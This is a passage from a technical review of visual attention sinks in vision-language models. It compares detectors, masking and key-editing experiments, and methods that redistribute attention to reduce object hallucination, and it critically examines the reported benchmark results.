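The sixth detector, which measures how much a token's attention score varies between queries, works only on Pixtral-12B. Only the centred cosine has an AUROC of at least .99 in all seven models. The hidden-state norm does well outside the Gemma family but falls to .25 in Gemma-4-E2B, where sinks tend to have smaller norms than other image tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute the norm detector to Kang and colleagues, but Kang's score is a ratio for a few fixed dimensions, so the comparison doesn't test Kang's score directly.

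Most of the highest-scoring tokens can be non-sinks even when the AUROC is .99, because sinks are rare. Gemma-4-E2B has about 1,080 image tokens and fewer than three sinks per image. If 1% of the other tokens score higher than a typical sink, those roughly eleven tokens are several times the number of sinks. When Zhang and colleagues took as many top-scoring tokens as there were sinks, only 7% were sinks in Gemma-4-E2B and 18% in Gemma-4-E4B. In the four models outside the Gemma family, the figure was 95% or more. The two smaller Gemma models also reuse keys from an earlier layer, so their scores come from different layers than the attention they are meant to predict.

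Zhang and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.5 for everyday use. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this selects about seven tokens per image. Four of them are sinks by the 100-times definition, and the others get 10 to 100 times an even share of attention. A threshold of 0.3 selects 84 tokens, far too many. In Pixtral-12B, 0.5 selects about ten tokens around a single sink, and isolating that sink requires a threshold above 0.8.

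### Copying the text sink's key

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether changing the keys would change the attention. They used 20 V\* images and the four non-Gemma models with strong sinks, and changed the keys in the layer where the sinks were strongest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the component of the sinks' keys along the text sink's key reduced the sinks' share of the in-image attention from 68% to zero. Removing a random direction instead reduced it only to 66%.

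They also copied the text sink's key onto eight randomly chosen image tokens, which had received almost no attention before:

| Model | Share of in-image attention with the text sink's key | Share with a random key of the same length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96% | 9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 1% |

Pixtral-12B's image keys mostly point away from the text sink's key, so even a random key stood out and drew 64% of the attention. The 1% in the table comes from a random key that the researchers first adjusted to match the other image keys along that direction.

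The copying result mostly follows from the attention formula, which gives tokens with identical keys identical weights. The text sink in Qwen3-VL-8B takes about 74% of the question's attention, so eight copies of it in the image would take at least 96% of the attention that goes to the image (592 to 26). The experiment confirms that the key is enough to make an image token a sink, but it doesn't explain how an ordinary patch comes to have such a key.

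The removal experiment is more informative, because we can't tell from the formula alone which part of a sink's key attracts the attention. How the removal affects the model's answers is a separate question.

### Tokens that keep decoding to the same odd word

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, applied the logit lens to image tokens at every layer. A patch that shows a phone typically decodes to nonsense at first and to words like "phone" after layer 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, some heavily attended background patches decode to "kwiet" in most layers. The researchers call these inert tokens and find them as follows:

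1. Decode each image token at every layer and note its most frequent word, called its anchor.
2. Give the token a score $S = D \cdot F \cdot A$. $D$ is the share of layers that decode to the anchor, $F$ reflects how many other image tokens have the same anchor, and $A$ reflects how much attention the token receives while the model generates its first ten tokens.
3. Average the scores of all tokens with the same anchor, and make a list of the anchors whose averages are unusually high.
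4. For each image token, calculate the share of layers that decode to any word on the list. The token is inert if this share exceeds a threshold, which an algorithm picks from the two peaks in the distribution for heavily attended tokens.

In LLaVA-1.5, about 1% of image tokens are inert, and roughly 75% of those are among the 5% that get the most attention. About 79% of inert tokens lie in the background, the same proportion as for tokens found with Kang's method. For image tokens chosen at random, the proportion would be 69%.

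Chen and colleagues argue that their method finds sinks more accurately than Kang's. They tested both methods on the image tokens that were among the ten most attended at each of the first five steps of generation, and theirs found these tokens with better precision and recall. The test favours their method, though, because its list of anchors already depends on attention during the first ten steps, whereas Kang's score doesn't use attention at all. The test tokens may also include patches of a large object that the model attends to for good reason.

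They also stress that Kang's method misses about 43% of the inert tokens. They count 16,438 inert tokens and 15,030 tokens selected by Kang's method. If both counts come from the images used to measure the overlap, a little over a third of the tokens Kang's method selects aren't inert.

In one image of a phone, two heavily attended inert tokens had no large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Chen and colleagues present this as a failure of Kang's method, but the tokens may have been encoder sinks, which have large values in other dimensions. Checking the two tokens' values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263 would test this.

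### Inert tokens and hallucination

Chen and colleagues report that the 300 heads that attend most to the image gave a larger share of their image attention to inert tokens when the model generated a hallucinated object than when it generated a real one. They don't compare objects at similar positions in the caption, which is also a weakness of the column counts for OPERA.

Their method for reducing hallucination, HAVAE, selects the 450 heads (300 in Qwen2-VL) that attend most to non-inert image tokens. It then increases those heads' attention to the image by adding a multiple of the layer's average attention map. The table shows results with greedy decoding, including F1 for the objects mentioned.

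| Model | CHAIR_S before | CHAIR_S after | F1 before | F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.2 | 18.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| Shikra | 56.8 | 15.8 | 75.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27.6 | 22.8 | 79.2 | 79.4 |

HAVAE improves LLaVA-1.5's results by a large margin without lowering F1. But the improvement can't come from taking attention away from the inert tokens, because HAVAE increases attention to every image token, including those. When Chen and colleagues also penalized attention to inert tokens, CHAIR_S was between 19.0 and 20.2, compared with 18.2 without the penalty. They concluded that the penalty was harmful, but with 500 captions the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the penalty could equally have had no effect.

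Inert tokens seem to matter for choosing the heads. When the researchers selected heads by their total attention to the image, CHAIR_S fell to 7.8, but F1 dropped to 65.8. The share of invented objects hardly changed, so the captions must have left out many more real objects.

### Which models have visual sinks

The table shows the share of in-image attention that goes to sinks on V\*, from Zhang and colleagues, and the share of COCO images in which an image token has a massive activation, from Ngnawé and colleagues.

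| Model | Base language model | Attention held by sinks (V\*) | Images with a massive activation (COCO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma 4 | 81% | – |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 76% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 73% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 66% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 24% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 12% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 2% | – |
| Molmo2-8B | Qwen3 | – | 100% |
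| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna (LLaMA-2) | – | 0% |

Sinks hold 2% of the in-image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The two models share a vision encoder but have different language models, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language model largely determines whether a model has visual sinks. A single pair can't prove this, since the two models may also differ in how they were trained.

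Among the 25 models in *Mind the Spike*, either all of those built on the same base language model had massive activations on image tokens or none did. How often the activations occurred still varied within a group. Three models built on Qwen3-8B had them on 13%, 62% and 100% of images, so the visual training matters too. A model's family name doesn't reliably predict whether it has them. Qwen2.5-VL has them at 32 billion parameters, but not at 3, 7 or 72 billion.

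Qwen3-VL-8B is unusual in having strong sinks on V\* but massive activations on few COCO images. Image size may explain some of this, because a V\* photograph gives the model about 3,300 tokens that could become sinks, while a COCO image resized to 512 pixels gives only 256. Running the same photographs at several sizes would test this. Until someone does, it is risky to assume that a model without sinks on COCO has none on larger images.

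Image tokens become sinks in the Gemma 4 models for a different reason. In most of these models' layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and a large image pushes the text sink outside the question's window. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the image to 261 tokens so that the whole prompt fit in the window, 37% to 49% of the question's attention in these layers went to the text before the image, and attention to the strongest image token fell to between a fifth and a third of its earlier level. The image tokens had apparently been receiving attention that would otherwise have gone to that text. Unlike the sinks in the other models, they also have value vectors of ordinary size, so a detector that looks for small value vectors fails on them.

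### How an image token becomes a sink

Ngnawé and colleagues traced each massive activation to the feed-forward part of a single layer. This part produces a huge value when its input points in a particular direction, which they estimated from the model's weights. The text-only base model already contains this mechanism, but image tokens usually trigger it later than the first text token does. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the text sink's activation appears at layer 6 and the image token's at layer 16. Earlier studies, mostly of LLaVA-1.5, had placed both activations in the first few layers.

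Visual sinks also depend on the text sink. When Ngnawé and colleagues stopped the token that would become a visual sink from attending to the text sink, the massive activation failed to appear on 75% to 100% of images in nearly all the models. They suggest that the text sink normally keeps this token from being overwritten. With the text sink blocked, the token's attention goes to other image tokens, which have larger value vectors and change its hidden state before it reaches the layer in question.

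Which patch becomes the sink depends partly on how little it has in common with the rest of the image. To measure this, Ngnawé and colleagues took each image token's vector before the language model's first layer and projected it onto the mean of the other image tokens. In nine of the ten models, the token that later became the sink had a projection in the lowest tenth on 43% to 97% of images, compared with 10% by chance. A low projection predicts the sink's location better than being in the background does, because the background covers 60% to 75% of the tokens.

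Corrupting an image can change where massive activations appear and whether they appear at all. Across six kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and heavy JPEG compression, massive activations appeared in 3,152 runs that previously had none and disappeared from 476. In the Qwen3-VL models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the activation moved to a different token in 85% to 100% of the runs that had one both before and after corruption. Sink positions found in a clean image therefore can't be reused for a corrupted copy.

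Another explanation concerns position. Most of these language models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. According to Ngnawé and colleagues' summary, *What Drives Attention Sinks?* (2026) attributes visual sinks to this decay across the image sequence together with massive activations. Chen and colleagues found that inert tokens in LLaVA-1.5 cluster in certain parts of the sequence, which gives some support for a role of position.

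But position can't be the whole explanation. When Ngnawé and colleagues swapped the hidden states of a future sink and another image token one layer before the massive activation appears, the activation moved to the other token's position on 63% to 100% of images in most models. The copying experiment also turned randomly placed tokens into sinks. Position may still influence which tokens acquire the right hidden state or key.

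### Do encoder sinks become visual sinks?

Most of the evidence suggests that Darcet and colleagues' high-norm patches and Kang's visual sinks are different tokens, although they look alike on an image. Luo and colleagues found that the two have their large values in different dimensions, and Fan and colleagues report that sinks formed in the language model become nearly parallel to the beginning-of-sequence token after the second layer's feed-forward block. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes sinks from the encoder from those formed in the language model. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, it traces the language-model sinks to early feed-forward blocks in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, and uses a separate threshold on raw activation size for each model.

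Researchers disagree about how much attention encoder sinks receive. Luo and colleagues found that they receive about seven times as much as an ordinary image token, and nearly as much as sinks formed in the language model (1.13% against 1.27%). Fan and colleagues conclude that the language model gives them little attention. Both groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

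The thresholds may explain some of it. Luo and colleagues found that attention rises with the encoder norm, so a threshold of 75 would include tokens with less attention than a threshold of 100 would. The comparison also matters, because a token with 1% of the in-image attention gets far more than its neighbours but would hardly be visible on a map next to a sink that takes 20% in some layer. Luo and colleagues' figure of 1.27% for language-model sinks is also an average over every token that passes Kang's threshold, including those with little attention, so the strongest of these sinks could get much more.

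Luo and colleagues give numbers for their claim, so for LLaVA-1.5 it is safer to assume that encoder sinks get extra attention, but only a moderate amount. A direct test would use the same images, group the tokens by encoder norm and report each group's attention in every layer as a multiple of an even share. It should also report the centred key cosine, which Zhang and colleagues didn't measure on LLaVA-1.5. If the cosine is near zero for encoder sinks, they attract attention differently from the text sink, and a detector based on the text sink's key will miss them.

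## Checking whether those image tokens carry content

A detector finds image tokens that draw attention, but it doesn't show what the model gets from them. Kang and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-1.5-7B can do without its visual sinks. Luo and colleagues conclude that encoder sinks in the same model hold a useful summary of the image. The two groups studied different tokens, so both conclusions can be right.

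Researchers have used three tests to check whether a suspected sink token carries content. They mask the token so that other tokens can't attend to it, then measure how the answers change. They measure what it adds to other tokens' hidden states (the residual stream). They also try to decode words or labels from its vector. Each test can mislead. A model may answer correctly after masking because it has the same information elsewhere, a large contribution may be the same for every image, and a vector can hold information that the model never uses.

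### Masking visual sinks

Kang and colleagues masked visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B while it answered POPE questions. In each layer, they selected the image tokens that scored at least 20 on their massive-activation test. They set the text tokens' attention scores for these tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they masked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. They chart both results but don't give the numbers in the text.

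The large effect of the random control is odd. In Kang and colleagues' example, a layer has eight sinks, which are only 1.4% of the image's tokens. Most random tokens also show background. By their count, 90.5% of all image tokens in COCO images lie in the background, compared with 93.7% of visual sinks.

One possible reason is that they drew new random tokens for every layer, which they list as a limitation. Masking eight random tokens per layer over 30 layers would affect about 200 different tokens, a third of the image, whereas the sinks stay much the same from layer to layer. A better control would pick eight random tokens once and mask them in every layer. Kang and colleagues also point out that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

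The mask is also incomplete, because it stops text tokens from attending to the sinks but still lets other image tokens do so. If a sink held useful information, a later patch could attend to the sink and carry that information to the text tokens. Stopping the other image tokens from attending to the sinks too would prevent this.

In a related experiment, Kang and colleagues blocked all attention to the image in selected heads. POPE performance fell most when they chose heads that attend strongly to the image and give much of that attention to ordinary patches. Blocking the remaining heads made little difference, though many of these barely attend to the image.

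### Removing a sink's pull on attention

Zhang and colleagues used a gentler intervention that changed only the keys. In every layer, they took the component of each image sink's key that points along the text sink's key and set it to the median for image tokens. Most of the attention that the image sinks lost went to the text sink, whose share of the attention from the question tokens rose by 10 to 21 percentage points in the four full-attention models with strong sinks.

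The answers to V\* questions barely changed. Accuracy stayed at 73% for Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B and at 50% for Pixtral-12B, but fell from 71% to 68% for InternVL3.5-8B. The models gave the same answer as before the edit on 94% to 99% of questions. Zhang and colleagues also applied the edit to InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B while the models reasoned for up to 192 tokens. The predicted probabilities shifted slightly at each step, but the shifts didn't grow as the text got longer. The lack of growth matters for captions, where small changes could accumulate.

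A drop in accuracy after such an edit doesn't prove that the sinks held content. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 68% to 61% on V\*, but the edit had also created a new concentration of attention in layer 2, nearly 1,000 times an even share. When Zhang and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers unedited, accuracy was 65%, close to the 66% that the unedited model scored on a second run. Anyone running a removal test should inspect the attention map afterwards.

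They also tried deleting the sinks from Qwen3-VL-8B with a pruning method that keeps only the most-attended half or quarter of the image tokens. The method kept the sinks when it used the original attention map, but dropped them when it used the edited map and kept a quarter of the tokens. The answers were identical in every case. This is limited evidence that the sinks carry no content, because dropping hundreds or thousands of ordinary tokens didn't change the answers either.

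V\* is also a poor test of whether a token summarises the scene, because a model could lose that summary and still identify the colour of a distant sign.

### What sinks add to the output

Kang and colleagues measured each token's contribution as the length of the vector it adds to a text token's hidden state. In the notation of the first section, this is

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,W_O v_j\|$$

where $W_O$ is the linear map that the layer applies after attention. On POPE, visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B contributed much less on average than other image tokens, despite their large weights. The average does include tokens that pass the threshold but receive little attention, which makes it lower.

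Zhang and colleagues avoid that problem by defining sinks by the attention they receive. They add up the contributions of all the visual sinks in an image and divide the length of the sum by the length of the head's whole output. They also measure the cosine between the output with the sinks and the output without them, which is 1 if the sinks don't change the output's direction. The table gives their results for the layer where each model's sinks are strongest.

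| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Sinks' contribution relative to output | Text sink's contribution relative to output | Cosine with and without sinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
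| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, the visual sinks hold 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the output from the whole prompt. The gap is partly due to these different denominators. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink takes 57% to 74% of the question's attention, depending on how the layers are chosen. The visual sinks would then hold at most 18% to 30% of the total, much closer to their 11% of the output.

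The value vectors are better evidence. In these four models, a visual sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's. It also points in a similar direction to the text sink's value vector, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about −0.1 for a typical image token. A visual sink therefore adds little, and what it adds is mostly the same as what the text sink already supplies.

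The text sink's value vector is about as short as a visual sink's, but its attention weight is so large that its contribution is 38% to 66% as long as the whole output. If that contribution is constant, as Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest for text-only models, it carries no information about the picture.

Differences between heads support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that heads giving most of their image attention to sinks gave the object only about a tenth of the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. Heads that gave less than half to sinks gave the object 10 to 30 times that even share. The heads that attend mostly to sinks therefore seem to be ones that aren't reading the image at that moment.

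### Gemma 4's image sinks

The contribution test gives the opposite result for Gemma 4. Its visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the output in the layers where they occur. A relative contribution above 1 is possible because the contributions of other tokens partly cancel those of the sinks. Without the sinks, the output of Gemma-4-E2B points in a direction almost unrelated to the original.

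Zhang and colleagues interpret these sinks as a substitute for the text sink, which the question tokens can't attend to in those layers. But when smaller images let the question tokens attend to the whole prompt, the freed attention spread over all the text before the image, and the text sink received little of it. The smaller images were also coarser, which may have affected the result.

Removing the sinks' pull on attention was a less informative test for Gemma 4 than for the other models, because the edit hardly weakened that pull. In Gemma-4-12B, the largest share of attention held by a single image token fell only from 15% to 13%. Even so, the model's predictions changed considerably on V\*, though they barely changed on HR-Bench 4K, another set of detailed photographs. Zhang and colleagues haven't found the reason for this difference.

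A sink can also make a large contribution without carrying information about the image. To test this, one could replace the value vectors of Gemma 4's sinks with their average over many images, as Sun and colleagues did with registers. If the answers got worse, the model would be using something specific to the image, and if they stayed the same, the sinks would be supplying a large constant.

### Decoding encoder sinks

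To find out what encoder sinks hold, Luo and colleagues passed LLaVA-1.5's image tokens through the language model and converted each result into a word. They blocked attention to the image tokens so that the tokens couldn't exchange information. Encoder sinks often produced words related to "cat" in 300 pictures of cats and to "person" in 300 pictures of people. Ordinary tokens did so much less often.

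Many of those ordinary tokens must have come from the background, where patches are unlikely to decode to "cat". Comparing encoder sinks with patches on the cat would show whether the sinks carry more information about the main object than the object's own patches do.

Luo and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on vectors taken directly from two vision encoders, CLIP and SigLIP. For each COCO image, they averaged the sink vectors and, for comparison, the vectors of five random ordinary tokens. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

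| Property | Chance | CLIP, ordinary tokens | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, ordinary tokens | SigLIP, sinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of object | 10% | 51.2% | 86.5% | 64.7% | 85.0% |
| Brightness of the image | 25% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 72.2% |
| Number of objects | 25% | 44.7% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 59.9% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |

Classifiers identify the object and the lighting much better from encoder sinks, but locate the object only slightly better. This agrees with Darcet and colleagues' results for DINOv2. But the classifiers read the encoder's output, so they can't show that the language model uses the same information.

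To test whether these tokens carry content, Luo and colleagues gave the language model either the encoder sinks alone or all the other image tokens. They used 600 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o had rated each question for the complexity of its image and for how much it depended on the whole scene. With the sinks alone, the model did well on "global" questions. Removing the sinks improved its results on "local" questions, which combined complex images with a need for detail.

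The label "global" needs some care, because the researchers assigned it to questions with simple images. A model may need only a few tokens to describe a simple diagram, and it can answer some questions from their wording alone. Two further runs would help test these possibilities, one with no image and one with three to five ordinary image tokens, about the number of encoder sinks in a typical image.

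Results from their method for using these tokens without retraining give modest support to the idea that the tokens carry content. The method moves encoder sinks to the front of the image sequence, so that every other image token can attend to them. On MathVista, a set of 1,000 mathematical questions with images, four models gained 0.4 to 1.8 points, or 4 to 18 questions. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, three of the four got slightly worse. This pattern fits the idea that the sinks hold a global summary of the image, but most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

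They also trained models with separate projectors for encoder sinks and ordinary tokens, and a module that selects between them. One small model's average score on four general benchmarks rose by up to 5.8 points, but LLaVA-7B's rose by only 0.04 to 0.21. Larger gains after retraining would show that a model can learn to use encoder sinks better, but not that existing models already rely on them.

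### Methods that strengthen "sinks"

Some researchers report less hallucination after strengthening sinks, which seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. The clearest case is EVAS, the method from *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025). It finds the head with the most "vision sinks" in one of the first layers and copies that head's attention pattern to all the other heads in the layer.

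The paper defines a vision sink as any image token that receives an average weight above 0.0015 or 0.002 from later tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, there are 611 tokens up to the end of the image. If a later token spread its attention evenly over them, each would get 0.0016, so a token can pass the lower threshold by receiving about an even share. A head counts as having "dense" sinks if at least 15% of its image tokens (87 of 576) pass. A head that put 90% of its attention on one patch would count as sparse, because only that token would pass.

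EVAS spreads attention over the image, and copying the pattern to all 32 heads would weaken any real sinks in the layer where it is applied. That layer is at about the depth where Kang and colleagues first see visual sinks form in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its results provide little evidence about whether those sinks carry content.

On LLaVA-1.5, EVAS lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0 to 36.4 while recall stayed at 75.2%, so the captions didn't improve by omitting real objects. Another table in the paper gives the baseline as 47.0, which makes the improvement 10.6 points instead of 14.6. InternVL improved from 45.8 to 32.4, but MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL improved by less than two points. Applying the method to layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5 left CHAIR_S between 46.8 and 49.8, so the benefit depends on changing the first two layers.

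Token-level Attention Intervention (TAI) comes closer to strengthening real sinks. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues) adds up the attention that each image token receives from other image tokens. It calls a token salient if its total exceeds a twentieth of the highest total in the layer, and a sink if it exceeds half. Every sink is therefore also salient, and every image has at least one "sink" in each layer, however evenly the attention is spread. The definition ignores attention from text tokens, so the selected tokens may not be sinks for the question.

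TAI multiplies the text tokens' attention to these image tokens, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. On POPE, the factor is 20 for both salient tokens and sinks, although the paper's formula requires a sink factor below 1. On CHAIR, the factor is 10 for salient tokens and 0.4 for sinks. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues explain the choice for POPE by suggesting that sinks hold global information.

Their results don't isolate that explanation, because no experiment strengthens the sinks alone. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 73.5 without TAI and 83.1 with it. When they applied the factor to every image token, F1 was 79.4, so about 60% of the gain comes from attending more to the image as a whole. The rest comes from strengthening only some tokens, and could be due to the many salient tokens, the few sinks or both. Running TAI on POPE with sink factors of 20, 1 and 0.4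 would show which.

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) deliberately put content into a text sink. The first token of a prompt can normally attend only to itself, so it can't contain anything about the image. They let this token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, before the model starts its answer. In all four vision-language models they tested, accuracy on M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, was 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than with the same step-by-step prompting without this change. On POPE, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +1.2 points.

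Later tokens may therefore be able to use content placed in a sink, though placing it there does little to reduce hallucination on POPE. The gains may also have another cause, because the change made the first token a weaker sink and moved attention to the rest of the prompt.

### Deleting highly attended tokens

*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAZY, a method that traces hallucinated objects to a few highly attended image tokens and sets those tokens to zero. These tokens lead the model to name a particular object, which would be hard to explain if they were empty sinks.

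A token that receives high attention at one word isn't necessarily a sink. A patch showing a dark rectangle, for example, may draw attention when the model writes "phone" and almost none when it writes "table". Wang and colleagues' masking experiment suggests that such misleading patches are common. To distinguish them from sinks, one could record how much attention each deleted token receives from every other object word in the caption. A sink should receive a lot from all of them, while a misleading patch should receive attention mainly from the word for the hallucinated object.

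Zhang and colleagues measured what percentage of the image tokens with at least 100 times an even share of attention were inside the box around the object in question. It was 85% in InternVL3-8B, which has no strong sinks, and 5% in Qwen3-VL-8B, which does. Deleting the most-attended tokens would therefore remove mostly the object in InternVL3-8B and mostly sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B.

Setting a token to zero can also disrupt the model even if the token carried no content, as Sun and colleagues found with massive activations. To test EAZY's explanation, researchers need to compare its results with those from zeroing tokens confirmed as sinks by their attention across many different words. If hallucinated objects disappear just as often, the method doesn't depend on finding misleading patches.

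### What still conflicts

Much of the disagreement about LLaVA-1.5 comes from papers using "sink" for different tokens. Kang and colleagues' detector tends to miss encoder sinks, so their masking probably left most of these untouched, and their results don't contradict Luo and colleagues'. Decoding the tokens also fits this distinction, since encoder sinks give words such as "cat", while Chen, Li and colleagues' inert tokens give odd ones such as "kwiet".

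The match isn't perfect, because some inert tokens may be encoder sinks. Luo and colleagues decoded tokens in isolation, while Chen and colleagues decoded them during normal processing. The same token could therefore decode to "cat" when it leaves the encoder and lose that content inside the language model. Decoding one set of encoder sinks both ways would test this.

It is also unclear whether the language model needs encoder sinks when it has all the other patches. Luo and colleagues showed that these sinks can be enough for some questions, but not that the model relies on them. The most useful experiment would be to mask the sinks with Kang's procedure, also block other image tokens from attending to them, and compare the effect with masking a fixed set of ordinary tokens, using both global questions and captions.

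The two accounts of global information lead to opposite predictions about hallucination. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues expect POPE scores to fall if the model attends less to tokens that summarise the scene. Luo and colleagues' results on local questions suggest that scores could rise, at least for questions about a small object in a crowded picture. A summary of a kitchen might also make a model more likely to answer yes when asked about an oven that isn't there. Strengthening and weakening only the encoder sinks on POPE's adversarial questions would show which prediction is right for LLaVA-1.5.

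## Redistributing attention away from sinks

If the visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B contribute as little as the masking results suggest, their attention could be more useful elsewhere. Kang and colleagues based Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR) on this idea. It moves attention weight from the sinks to the rest of the image. VAR has a small effect on hallucination, and two other groups who ran it found almost no effect or a slightly harmful one. Some later methods have much larger effects, but they also do more than move attention away from the sinks.

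### How VAR moves the attention

VAR works in every layer except the last. For each text token, including the words of the question, it goes through the layer's heads one by one:

1. Add up the head's attention to the image. If the total is under 0.2, leave the head alone.
2. Calculate what share of that attention goes to image tokens that aren't sinks. If the share is below a threshold $\rho$, leave the head alone.
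3. Take a fraction $p = 0.6$ of the attention on every sink, in the text as well as the image.
4. Give it to the non-sink image tokens, in proportion to what each already had.

Kang and colleagues find the sinks with their massive-activation score. They set $\rho$ to 0.5 for hallucination tests, 0.8 for general questions and 0.9 for tests of fine visual detail, so the hallucination setting edits the most heads. If the sinks hold a total of $S$ and the other image tokens a total of $V$, the new weight of a non-sink image token is

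$$\alpha'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\left(1 + \frac{pS}{V}\right)$$

Suppose a head's attention looks like this:

| Tokens | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text sink | .40 | .16 |
| Image sinks | .10 | .04 |
| Other image tokens | .25 | .55 |
| Other text | .25 | .25 |

The image gets .35 of the attention, and 71% of that goes to non-sink tokens, so the head qualifies at $\rho = 0.5$ but not at 0.8. The sinks hold .50, and moving .30 of this to the non-sink patches multiplies each patch's weight by 2.2. A patch with a weight of .05 rises to .11 and one with .01 rises to .022, so the first still has five times the weight of the second.

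VAR raises the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the ordinary text from 1:1 to 2.2:1. It increases attention to the image as a whole, but it can't direct the head to the right patch. If the head gives .05 of its attention to a dark rectangle that looks like a phone and .01 to a cup that is really there, the rectangle gains more attention than the cup.

### Why the ratios don't change

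The proportional rule in step 4 copies something that softmax does anyway. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that token $j$ gets from token $i$ before the softmax, the ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{im}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{im})$$

A sink's score affects the other tokens' weights only through the softmax denominator, which they all share. Lowering the sink's score or deleting the sink therefore multiplies all the other weights by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. *Beyond the Sink Token* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit must also change the other tokens' scores to change their relative weights.

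In *Look Clearly Before Answering*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took an attention head of LLaVA-1.5 that attended mostly to background patches, removed the most-attended patches and rescaled the rest. After they had removed ten, a man's head became the most prominent region. Its patches had already ranked eleventh and twelfth, and removing the ten above them only made them easier to see. When they removed twelve, the patches showing the man's head were removed too.

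The ratios stay the same only within a single head, and VAR edits only some heads. In Kang and colleagues' examples, the edited heads tend to attend to the relevant object, so strengthening them can shift the layer's combined output towards that object. The edit also changes the hidden states that later layers use to compute their queries and keys, so ratios in those layers can rise or fall.

### Small gains on hallucination

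The table shows VAR's effect on CHAIR and on POPE's F1.

| Model | CHAIR_S before | CHAIR_S after | CHAIR_I before | CHAIR_I after | POPE before | POPE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 | 43.2 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6 | 17.3 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 42.9 | 40.6 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| VILA-13B | 31.0 | 29.7 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 84.2 | 85.1 |
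| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 | 31.8 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 |

All the changes go in the right direction, but most are small. If CHAIR_S was measured on the usual 500 images, the improvement would be nine fewer captions with hallucinated objects for LLaVA-1.5-7B and two fewer for Qwen2-VL-7B. On POPE's 27,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.1 points, or about 300 questions, which is more than chance would normally produce. However, Kang and colleagues chose their settings on a random 10% of benchmark questions and then included those questions in the reported scores, so the test wasn't entirely separate from the tuning.

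The baseline for LLaVA-1.5-13B looks wrong. Its scores of 20.6 and 6.2 suggest that it hallucinates less than half as often as the 7B model, although the high-resolution version of the same 13B model scores about the same as the 7B. OPERA's paper reports exactly those scores for the 7B model with a 64-token limit, and its figures for 512 tokens match the 45.0 and 14.7 in the first row. A shorter limit alone can explain such a gap. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) got a CHAIR_S of 20.8 from LLaVA-1.5 at 64 tokens and 51.8 at 256. Kang and colleagues don't state a limit for CHAIR, so the rows aren't safe to compare with each other, and the change within a row is meaningful only if both runs used the same limit.

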